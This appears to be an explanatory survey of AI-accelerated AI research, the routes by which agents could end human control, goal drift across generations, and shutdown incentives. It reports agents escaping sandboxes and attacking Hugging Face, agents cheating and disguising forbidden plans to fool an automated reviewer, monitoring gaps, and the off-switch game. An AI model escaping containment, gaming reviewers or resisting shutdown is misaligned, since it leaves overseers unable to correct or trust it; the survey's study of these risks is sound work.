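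The estimate of AI's share is harder for outsiders to check than the estimate of the pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted in the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

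The acceleration could have other causes, such as hiring. Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. That total includes sales staff and others who do no research, but a company that hires many more researchers would expect some acceleration even without AI.

Internal models make it hard to maintain that AI progress has kept a steady pace apart from a single jump with Mythos. The Indian Express lists three such models, whose training runs ended between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the public record of released models could be read that way.

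This may explain why some earlier assessments reported less acceleration. In September, Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration. The same month, Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. METR later had data on models newer than those the public could see, and its estimate of 1.9 is compatible with a true value below two. Naam's evidence was about OpenAI, and METR's estimate for Anthropic does not show that OpenAI has sped up as well.

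### When would the acceleration sustain itself?

AI research can sustain its own acceleration only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. A company can double its pace without setting off an intelligence explosion. If a new tool makes every researcher twice as fast but then never improves, research stays at the higher speed or slows again as the easy discoveries run out.

Economists have a simple model for this. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed a theory of economic growth in which ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, and researchers such as Tom Davidson have since applied the same reasoning to AI. In the version for AI, A is the level of software: how much a developer can get out of a given amount of hardware. R is the research effort that goes into improving it. The growth rate of A is

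k × R^a × A^(−b)

where k is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent a captures how much extra effort helps. If a is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the pace, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent b captures how much harder further progress becomes as the software improves.

Software progress in this sense needs no new chips. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a project called DataComp for Language Models, which used a model to select the best training text from the web. A language model trained on that text reached 64% on a standard knowledge test with 40% less computing power than the previous best method. The same hardware could train about 1.7 such models in the time it used to take to train one.

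While people do the research, R rises only as fast as a company can hire. With illustrative values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, and a constant number of researchers, each doubling of A takes 2^0.4, or about 1.32, times as long as the last. Progress therefore slows unless the company keeps adding people.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, doubling the software's efficiency lets that hardware run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles along with A. The extra effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.6 (about 1.52), while the harder problems divide it by 2^0.4 (about 1.32). The growth rate rises by a factor of 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last.

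With the values swapped (a = 0.4 and b = 0.6), the harder problems outweigh the extra effort, and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before. The ratio r = a/b, known as the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates by itself if r is above 1, but slows down if r is below 1, even with AI doing all the work.

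The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes a year.

| Returns to research | Fifth doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.5 (a = 0.6, b = 0.4) | 6.9 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| r = 1 (a = b) | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| r = 0.67 (a = 0.4, b = 0.6) | 21 months | 42 months | 20 years |

Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times as efficient. If r stayed at 1.5 forever, the time per doubling would shrink so quickly that the software's efficiency in the model would become infinite after 7.7 years. The model must break down at some point, since no program can do unlimited work on a finite number of chips.

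The table also shows that returns above 1 do not guarantee a sudden explosion, since the first few doublings come only slightly faster than one a year. The pace depends on how long the first doubling takes once AI has taken over the research. If it took two months instead of twelve, the ten doublings with r = 1.5 would fit into a year.

In a 2023 talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson suggested that AI able to automate all AI research might initially make software progress ten times as fast, though diminishing returns might prevent this. He guessed that software had driven about half of AI progress in the previous five years, and computing power the rest. If only the software half became ten times as fast, overall progress would be about 5.5 times as fast.

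We can't tell from METR's finding which row of the table is closest to reality. The pace at Anthropic could have doubled whether returns were above or below 1, because AI started helping with work that only people had done before. The rows diverge only later, as the easier gains run out.

### What the growth model leaves out

In the model, research effort consists entirely of thinking. But AI researchers also need computing power, and a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments they can run.

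Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally, so that R is the square root of their product. If software efficiency doubles, the amount of thinking doubles but the hardware for experiments stays the same, so R rises by a factor of only 1.41. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the values that produced an acceleration earlier, growth now slows, and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last.

Someone who expects an explosion can reply that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If a training method needs half as much, researchers can run twice as many training experiments on the same chips. If every experiment benefited in this way, the original argument for an explosion would hold. However, many discoveries about large models may require experiments on large models, and developers tend to use efficiency gains to build bigger models. The disagreement is about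 how well small experiments predict results at full scale.

Developers also keep buying chips, so hardware is not fixed. New chips would speed up progress in any version of the model, but the acceleration would then depend partly on factories and power stations, which take much longer to build than software.

Data is another constraint. Yang and colleagues point out that expert human data is expensive and increasingly scarce. Human feedback also becomes less useful for improving models as they approach human ability in a field. Models can generate their own training data or learn by trial and error from running code. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Choosing a promising research direction is harder to learn this way, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

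The model also leaves out the time each step takes. Training a large AI model can take weeks or months, and the next round of improvement has to wait for it unless researchers find gains that need no retraining. Outside AI laboratories, tests can take much longer. Anthropic wrote in June that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Such delays limit how fast AI could change fields such as medicine, but they would not necessarily slow the research that produces better AI.

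METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic that would stop AI capabilities from advancing over the next 12 months, and saw no evidence of major ones in algorithms, computing power or data. But Infobae reports that METR is not confident in this conclusion, and that its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

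A more direct test would compare two generations of AI systems that do AI research. Pu and colleagues recommend starting the old and new versions of an improvement process from the same point, giving both the same budget and counting all the resources each uses. If the newer version makes larger gains, better AI is better at improving AI. To estimate returns to research, a company would then need to let each generation work on its own successor, with the same amount of hardware, and measure whether each doubling of efficiency took less time than the last. Companies may already have some of this information, but it is the kind they are least willing to publish.

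### How soon could it happen?

People who expect AI to accelerate AI research now have better evidence than they had at the start of the year. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

In its June essay, Anthropic described three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls at roughly its present level. In the second, AI does most of the development while people set the direction, and 100 people can do work that would otherwise take 100,000. In the third, AI systems design their own successors. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic expects computing power to be the only limit on the pace in the third future.

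Under the growth model with a = 0.6, the middle scenario's thousandfold increase in research effort would initially make software progress about 63 times as fast, assuming experiments could keep up. People would still choose the research, so extreme acceleration does not require AI to act entirely alone. METR made a similar point in May, when it criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

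Anthropic told investors in its filing that it believes its internal use of Claude compounds its gains, "continuously accelerating our pace of development". This claim goes further than the evidence. METR's estimate supports the claim that Claude speeds up the work, but does not show that the speed-up will keep growing. In September, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that AI was feeding back into AI research but that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining. A company preparing to sell shares has an obvious reason to describe its advantage as Anthropic does, though it also warns in the filing that using AI to build AI could pose a considerable safety risk.

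Mowshowitz thinks time is short. He writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, although he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. The extrapolation is indeed naive. Within about six weeks, published estimates of the acceleration in AI research rose from at least 1.5 times, in Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 5.5, to 1.7 in the report on Haiku 5.5, and then to 1.9 from METR. But METR explains that its figure is higher than 1.7 because it included unreleased models. Much of the rise therefore came from better information about the past year, so it can't be projected forward as if research had sped up that much in six weeks.

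Other forecasts point to 2028. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March of that year, though companies often miss their targets. In September more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published a paper on the pace of AI development. They wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028.

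Contributors to the forecast include people who work for the leading companies and some of those companies' best-known critics, so it is hard to dismiss as either marketing or alarm. But it assumes that a trend in the length of tasks continues, and it concerns what AI can do, which is easier to extrapolate than how much faster research would then go. Only a year earlier, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) had suggested that, on recent trends, agents might match people on such projects "in under a decade". It noted that in some economic models many years of progress would then take only months, and that experts disagreed about whether this would happen.

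Anthropic has committed to treating some levels of acceleration as warnings. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models improve, includes thresholds for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

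Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of its report, thinks Anthropic has also crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, it did not declare that its threshold for automated research had been crossed. Mowshowitz (2026) disputes that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions. According to his summary, METR concluded that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, but thinks the pace could by default accelerate further. On 5 November he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its policy.

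## By what steps could self-directing agents end human control for good?

AI could speed up its own development without taking control away from anyone. The argument that self-directing agents could end human control for good needs five premises:

1. People give agents open-ended work.
2. What the agents pursue differs from what people intend.
3. Human checking falls behind what the agents do.
4. Agents gain a hold on systems that people need.
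5. People cannot reverse the result.

The last premise would make the outcome existential. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a disaster catastrophic, but not existential, if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population and people can eventually recover. The Black Death is one of their examples. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which no viable civilisation can return, and disempowerment. Disempowered people might live comfortably but have no influence over the direction of civilisation and no realistic way to regain it.

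### Open-ended work and unintended goals

Some researchers openly want AI to do open-ended work. Yang and colleagues want people only to start the process, after which a language model would gather its own data, judge its own output and retrain itself. Cost also gives companies a reason to reduce human involvement. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, paid human researchers $150 an hour, while an AI agent cost about $4 an hour to run. They started 30 runs from ideas written by experienced researchers and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The agents did about equally well in both sets, so a company has less reason to pay a person to set the direction.

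But agents can be useful without doing open-ended work. An agent can analyse a problem and recommend an action, and a person can decide whether to carry it out. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that developers should justify each increase in an agent's authority separately, rather than grant it automatically because the model has improved. The first premise would be false if developers followed this rule as agents became more capable and, as a result, AI systems almost never both chose a problem and carried out the solution.

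The summer's break-ins support the second premise, because the agents sought a passing score by means the testers had ruled out. Agents can also pursue the wrong goals in more ordinary jobs. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave models a record of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and the feedback each action had received. In more than 60% of new cases, leading models of the time chose actions that had earned good feedback before but harmed the user or the business. A customer service agent, for example, might learn that refunds please customers and offer them to people who had not asked. Working in groups may make this worse, as researchers at Anthropic found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

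A sceptic can reply that these are bad habits, which developers can train away, and that an agent that seeks good ratings is very different from one whose goals conflict with human control. The second premise would look false if each new generation of models misbehaved less in tests they could not tell apart from real work. Better results in recognisable tests would be weaker evidence, since a model might behave well only when it detects a test.

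Some disasters do not require self-directing agents. A person trying to seize power could supply the goal and the strategy, and use agents that do exactly as they are told. Most people would still lose control, but to that person rather than to the agents.

### Checking, dependence and recovery

People could fall behind in checking AI work because there is too much of it or because it is too hard to judge. At Anthropic, software already does nearly all the monitoring for dangerous behaviour. Conitzer compares people approving the work of advanced AI to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". He thinks that if experienced judges defer to a fairly simple system on a familiar question, people would find it hard to resist a superhuman AI's endorsement of an even more capable one.

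However, people can stay in control without approving every action. Narrow permissions, automatic limits and rehearsed emergency procedures can constrain an agent that nobody is watching. Checking work is also sometimes much easier than doing it. For example, a person can use a program to verify a mathematical proof they could never have found themselves.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) suggest an experiment to test this premise. One team uses an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI's help. If reviewers kept catching nearly all the errors as the models hiding them improved, checking would be keeping up, at least for that kind of work.

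Agents could gain control of essential systems by breaking into them, or people could hand the systems over. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may keep the authority to shut an AI system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services without it. If many organisations depend on the same model, one fault could affect them all at once.

However, societies have learned to manage dangerous technologies such as aviation and nuclear power. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that institutions can adapt, but say this history does not show whether they will adapt in time. Regular drills would provide better evidence. A hospital that uses agents to schedule operations could run without them one day a month. If the drills went smoothly year after year, the fourth premise would be false for that hospital. If each drill went worse than the last, the hospital would be losing its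 ability to operate without agents.

The claim that people could never reverse the result is the hardest to support. The best argument for it is that an AI system might oppose recovery, which an earthquake or a virus cannot do. A system that needed control to reach its goals would have reason to obstruct every attempt to take it back.

But people live in many places and in very different conditions, so some could probably adapt even to a worldwide disaster. Recovery would not have to restore today's institutions. Grey and Segerie cite an argument that a collapse with no later rebuilding is possible but extremely unlikely. That argument is less reassuring if the cause of the collapse remains active, or if people lose their influence without any collapse.

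No experiment could disprove the fifth premise, but the premise would become much less plausible if people repeatedly took back functions that agents had run for years, including when the agents resisted.

### The abrupt route and the gradual route

In the abrupt route, a very capable AI system acts against human opposition and wins. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell such a story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). As Conitzer describes it, the system begins to think in something like a different language, whose concepts differ from ours as scientific concepts differ from those of folk theory, so safeguards that look for dangerous thoughts miss them. The takeover itself uses fairly mundane actions that people can understand, though Conitzer presumes that Yudkowsky and Soares chose these to make the story accessible and convincing.

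To succeed, such a system would have to withstand governments trying to stop it, and no known system has done so. The safeguard that fails in the story still has some value, since investigators learned much of what they know about the July agents' motives from reasoning the agents wrote in plain language. The abrupt route becomes more plausible if future models stop reasoning in a form people can read.

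An AI system might not need to direct the whole disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a single action could start a chain of failures that continues after the AI has stopped, spreading through existing dependencies such as those between electricity, communications and transport.

In the gradual route, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025, people hand over one function after another until they have no influence left. Grey and Segerie stress that no single AI system has to misbehave for this to happen.

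Suppose a finance ministry uses agents to draft tax rules because the agents are faster and make fewer mistakes than its officials. When the officials who used to write the rules retire, the ministry does not replace them. Ten years later, the minister can still reject a draft, but nobody at the ministry can write another or explain what is wrong with the one they have. Each decision was reasonable, and the minister never gave up any formal power.

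The gradual route has an obvious weakness, which is that it leaves people time to turn back. Delegation becomes an existential catastrophe only if people permanently lose every realistic means of reversing it, and Sienicki and Sienicki say that any argument that this route leads to catastrophe must explain how that would happen. One possibility is that governments and employers have listened to ordinary people partly because they needed their work and their taxes. If agents did most of the work, people who objected would have less to bargain with. But people would still be in charge, at least at first, and they would have their own reasons to keep control.

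The two routes could also combine. A society that cannot run its power grid without agents is more exposed to a sudden attack, and a crisis may persuade people to hand over even more control.

### How capable would the AI have to be?

Conitzer distinguishes three levels of outcome if self-improving AI takes off. The first two columns of the table below describe his levels, and the other two apply them to the abrupt and gradual routes.

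| Level | What the AI can do | Abrupt route | Gradual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Hack systems and prove theorems far more easily than today, but affect the physical world only through existing connections | Difficult, because the AI still needs people to maintain power stations and make chips | Possible wherever work is mainly digital |
| Second | Run robot factories and build new ones, while reasoning in terms that people understand | Much easier, because the AI can maintain its own hardware | Reaches physical work too |
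| Third | Understand the world in ways that people cannot grasp | People might not recognise what was happening | People could not give useful guidance even if asked |

Conitzer illustrates the third level with the example of asking your dog whether the two of you should move to Japan or Turkey. A dog can show you whether it wants dinner or a trip to the park first, but it can't compare the two countries. Similarly, an AI system might sincerely ask people what they want and learn nothing useful from the answer.

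Conitzer is not convinced by the view, held by some people, that this level is impossible because humans can eventually understand anything, even if slowly. He imagines aliens who can predict the result of any experiment in Newtonian mechanics but have such poor intuition for the subject that they could never conceive of the wheel. People might likewise be able to check an AI system's predictions without seeing what the system could do with them.

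How worried we should be depends heavily on the level. Better computer security might be enough at the first level, where an AI system that attacked people would also be attacking its own supply of electricity and spare parts. At the third level, human checking fails almost by definition. Conitzer does not know how anyone would argue that the second level is likely but the third is not, and he is unsure whether anyone has thought much about the question. Confidence in the abrupt route therefore depends heavily on a guess about what more capable AI could do. The gradual route needs less capability, because AI only has to be good enough for people to prefer it.

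### How could goals change from one generation to the next?

Suppose developers build an AI system that reliably accepts correction from people, and then let it build its successor. The first system trains the successor with new data, rewards and tests, and the successor will accept correction only if that training also produces this behavior.

Small risks add up over many generations. If each generation keeps the property with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the property survives ten generations with probability 0.99^10, or about 0.90, and 100 generations with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

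This calculation assumes that nobody notices or repairs a loss, but the result depends as much on the quality of the checks as on the reliability of the training. If tests catch and repair half of the losses before the next generation, the chance of an unrepaired loss falls to 0.5% per generation, and the property has a 0.61 probability of lasting 100 generations. If they catch and repair nine in ten, that probability rises to 0.90.

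The generations may not be independent, either. Suppose every generation uses the same training method, which has a 99% chance of being sound. If a sound method always works and an unsound one always fails, the property survives all 100 generations with probability 0.99. Similarity between generations can therefore help, but similarity between a system and whatever checks it is dangerous because both may miss the same flaw. The figure of 0.99 may also not stay fixed, since more capable systems may be harder to test.

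Experiments on agents that modify themselves show that safety can decline without anyone intending it. In one, Shao and colleagues let models write their own programming exercises and learn from solving them. They tested the models' safety every ten steps over 200 training steps and found that it declined gradually.

In another experiment, a coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and saved the strategies it learned, while its model's weights stayed the same. With those strategies in its memory, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% before. The share of requests for which it successfully produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

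The agents were 2025 models changing themselves rather than building new generations of AI systems, and they were learning to do tasks better, not to stay safe. The results show that safety is not preserved automatically, but they do not measure how much of it would be lost if developers tested for it at every step.

Pu and colleagues describe an experiment that is closer to the problem of inheritance. It used Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites a second agent, which does the tasks, and also rewrites its own method for making improvements. When researchers included tasks that rewarded skipping the check that a website is genuine, the first agent added a standing instruction to skip it. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on tasks that didn't reward the habit.

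The effect continued after its cause was removed. A person could delete a written instruction like this one once they found it, but a habit stored in a model's weights would be harder to find and remove. Pu and colleagues report that evidence of successful repair across successive versions is still limited.

### Can AI do the checking?

If people cannot check AI systems fast enough, other AI systems might help. Chen and colleagues offer some of the best evidence for this. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known alignment failures, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a web page. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents could not see the test questions or train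 the small model to imitate a stronger one.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never been told about and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors the agents, because their figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the 28 human researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. Chen and colleagues do not treat the two results as a direct contest.

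They also asked a weaker model to improve a stronger one, as would have to happen if each generation of models trained the next. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, close to the 72% scored by the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered the same ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

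Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute had argued three months earlier that automated safety research could go badly wrong even if no agent tried to sabotage it. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents provides the evidence that the next is safe. At each step, somebody has to judge what the evidence as a whole shows. They call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning one that has no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

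Training agents to win human approval makes the problem worse because it removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that reviewers may not expect. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Evidence from many studies can mislead if the studies share a weakness. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a new system is secretly working against its developers, and ten independent studies each halve the odds. The chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten studies depend on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the studies provide no evidence. The chance that the system is working against its developers is then about 5%, fifty times higher, even though no individual study contains a mistake.

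Other sciences often correct such errors through later experiments. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory persuaded the field otherwise. In alignment research, people might discover their mistake only by releasing a dangerous system.

The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing tests can measure, and they accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They show that agents can improve a score once people have chosen good measures, while Bowkis and colleagues doubt that agents can be trusted to choose the measures and decide what the scores mean. Chen and colleagues also found that methods agents developed using only one test did not work well on other tests, which supports this doubt.

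Their agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, but a few tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that an automated reviewer would approve it. None of the best methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. However, the monitor that approved the agents' code and the one that confirmed cases of cheating both ran on Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. If that model fails to recognize some kinds of cheating, the true rate could be higher. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trying hard to avoid detection would be a tougher test.

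Conitzer welcomes help from AI but calls fully automated alignment research "a contradiction in terms". If people start the process and then step back, designing the automated researcher is the last alignment work they do, so any mistake in it remains. He thinks such a system would be better than nothing if companies start recursive self-improvement anyway. The present evidence supports using agents to fix failures that people can measure, but not letting them make the final decision about whether their successors are safe.

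### Carlsmith's calculation

Joseph Carlsmith quantified an argument of this kind in a 2022 report, published before the release of ChatGPT. He estimated the probability that each of six premises would be true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works, at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
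| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the dangerous systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

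Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Both figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still influential. Such estimates are sensitive to their inputs. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five probabilities raises the result from about 5% to 12%.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct because each one assumes the earlier premises are true, but estimating them is difficult. To judge the fifth premise, for example, you have to imagine a world in which AI systems have already sought power and caused a trillion dollars of damage. People there have failed to control AI at least once, which should make you more worried about whether they can do it next time. If you forget this and use your present confidence in human control, the result will be too low. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and warns that you can make almost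 any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

A chain also covers only one route. Carlsmith's requires AI systems to seek power and cause enormous damage, so it leaves out a gradual handover in which neither happens. Sienicki and Sienicki avoid this problem by dividing the total risk into two parts:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

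Here Q is the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome if a catastrophe happens. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and Q is 90%, the first part is 1%. If the chance of a permanent loss of influence without a catastrophe is 2%, the total is 3%, and someone who considered only catastrophes would miss two-thirds of the risk. These figures are illustrative, and Sienicki and Sienicki do not offer estimates.

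### The weakest links

Sienicki and Sienicki decline to rank the assumptions behind existential risk from AI, but they say the steps that lead to a permanent outcome are the most uncertain. The evidence for the five premises fits that judgement. People are giving agents more open-ended work, agents have pursued things nobody intended, and people read only a tiny share of what agents do. There is much less evidence that agents have a hold on essential systems, and none that people would be unable to take back control.

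The missing evidence will be hard to obtain. How quickly a company recovers from a break-in is weak evidence of how a whole civilisation would recover from losing its communications and food supply at the same time. Both optimists and pessimists about recovery are extrapolating well beyond anything that has happened.

In the abrupt route, six kinds of protection might have to fail: alignment, testing, containment, governance, emergency intervention and recovery. If each had a 10% chance of failing independently, all six would fail together only once in a million cases. But they may share computer networks, AI models or a mistaken assumption. A 1% chance of one fault that disabled all six would make the risk at least 10,000 times as high.

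Measurements can reduce some of the uncertainty before a disaster happens. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring how often people detect a particular dangerous behaviour in time, how often they then stop it, and how often essential services can be preserved or restored after a disruption. For the gradual route, they recommend retaining people who know how to do the work and maintaining alternatives that do not depend on the same AI, so that people can still reverse a decision to delegate.

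## Why not switch the agents off or halt the research?

A developer can usually switch off its own agents without asking anyone, and many newcomers to the subject think this ability removes the risk. Alan Turing raised the idea in a 1951 lecture, when he imagined keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Halting the research that produces more capable agents is harder, because a company that stops its own research cannot make its rivals stop theirs.

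### How OpenAI stopped its agents

OpenAI could stop its agents in July without their cooperation because it controlled the computers they ran on. On 20 July it shut down the service that ran its training environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company also paused all research-cluster work in which a leading model could run code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, and barred its researchers from using it.

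Switching the agents off required someone to notice what they were doing, and OpenAI took ten weeks to understand it. In August it began requiring staff to pause any activity that its monitoring system flags as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Yet if California's complaint is accurate, the run that escaped on 20 September continued for two hours after OpenAI detected it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers.

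OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Some escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and says it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the repairs.

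Encrypting a model works only if nobody else has a copy. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as those in the July attack. Anyone can download an open-source model, so its developer cannot withdraw it. If thousands of people had already put the same model on their own computers, an agent would not have to copy itself there.

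The more people depend on agents, the more it costs to stop them. Suppose an alarm suggests an attack, which would cost $1 million if real, and pausing the agents for an hour costs $10,000. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is genuine is above 1%. If hospitals rely on the same agents and the pause costs $500,000, the chance has to exceed 50%. Recalling agents already on sale, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed, would impose such costs on many customers at once. Security may also come to depend on agents. OpenAI expects models soon to do most of its security work, including defence against other models, so switching off every model would also disable that defence.

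### The off-switch game

A capable agent might also try to prevent a shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what would give an agent a reason not to disable its off switch.

In their game, a robot is considering an action but does not know how much the action is worth to a person. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Being off is worth 0 to the person. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the person.

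Suppose the agent from the gym case is deciding whether to cancel a stranger's booking. Cancelling is worth 10 to its user if the user would approve, and −10 if not. The table shows the average result of acting at once and of asking first, with a user who never makes a mistake and with one who gives the wrong answer one time in ten.

| Agent's confidence that the user would approve | Act at once | Ask a user who never errs | Ask a user who errs one time in ten |
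|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

An unsure agent gains a lot by asking, because the user will block the action if it is bad. The gain shrinks as the agent becomes more confident and disappears when it is certain. If the user sometimes makes mistakes, a confident agent does better by not asking. In this example, the agent has a reason to ask only while it is more likely than the user to be wrong.

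Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the advantage of waiting as

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the value of the action to the person, E means the average over what the robot thinks U might be, and π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of that value. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the better of acting at once and switching off. In the first row of the table, with a user who never errs, Δ is 6 − 2 = 4. If the person decided by tossing a coin, π would be one half whatever the action was worth, and waiting would never beat the better alternative. The robot therefore has a reason to respect the switch only if the person's decision tells it something about what the person wants. A power cut tells it nothing.

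Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate human error with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. The person lacks judgement in this example, rather than the machine as in "toddlers with power tools". An agent far more capable than people might come to see all of us as lacking judgement too.

Later papers change the details, but this difficulty remains. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the person's mistakes as typically unrealistic, and works out what the robot would do under any other assumptions about them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a person who reasons well within limited abilities. It too says that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what the person wants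 and knows the person to be irrational.

Developers could try to keep their agents unsure, but customers may prefer more confident ones. An agent that cannot tell good actions from bad ones is not much use, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss of usefulness grows as the agent has more actions to choose from.

The main objection to the model is that it assumes the robot already wants whatever is best for the person. The July agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway, so making them less sure of what people wanted would probably not have stopped them. Uncertainty would help more with an agent that misjudges its situation. For example, an agent that wrongly thinks it is in a simulation could ask. Another limitation, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that the robot in their game can learn what the person wants only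 from the person's use of the switch. A robot with other sources of information might have less reason to wait.

### Conitzer's game

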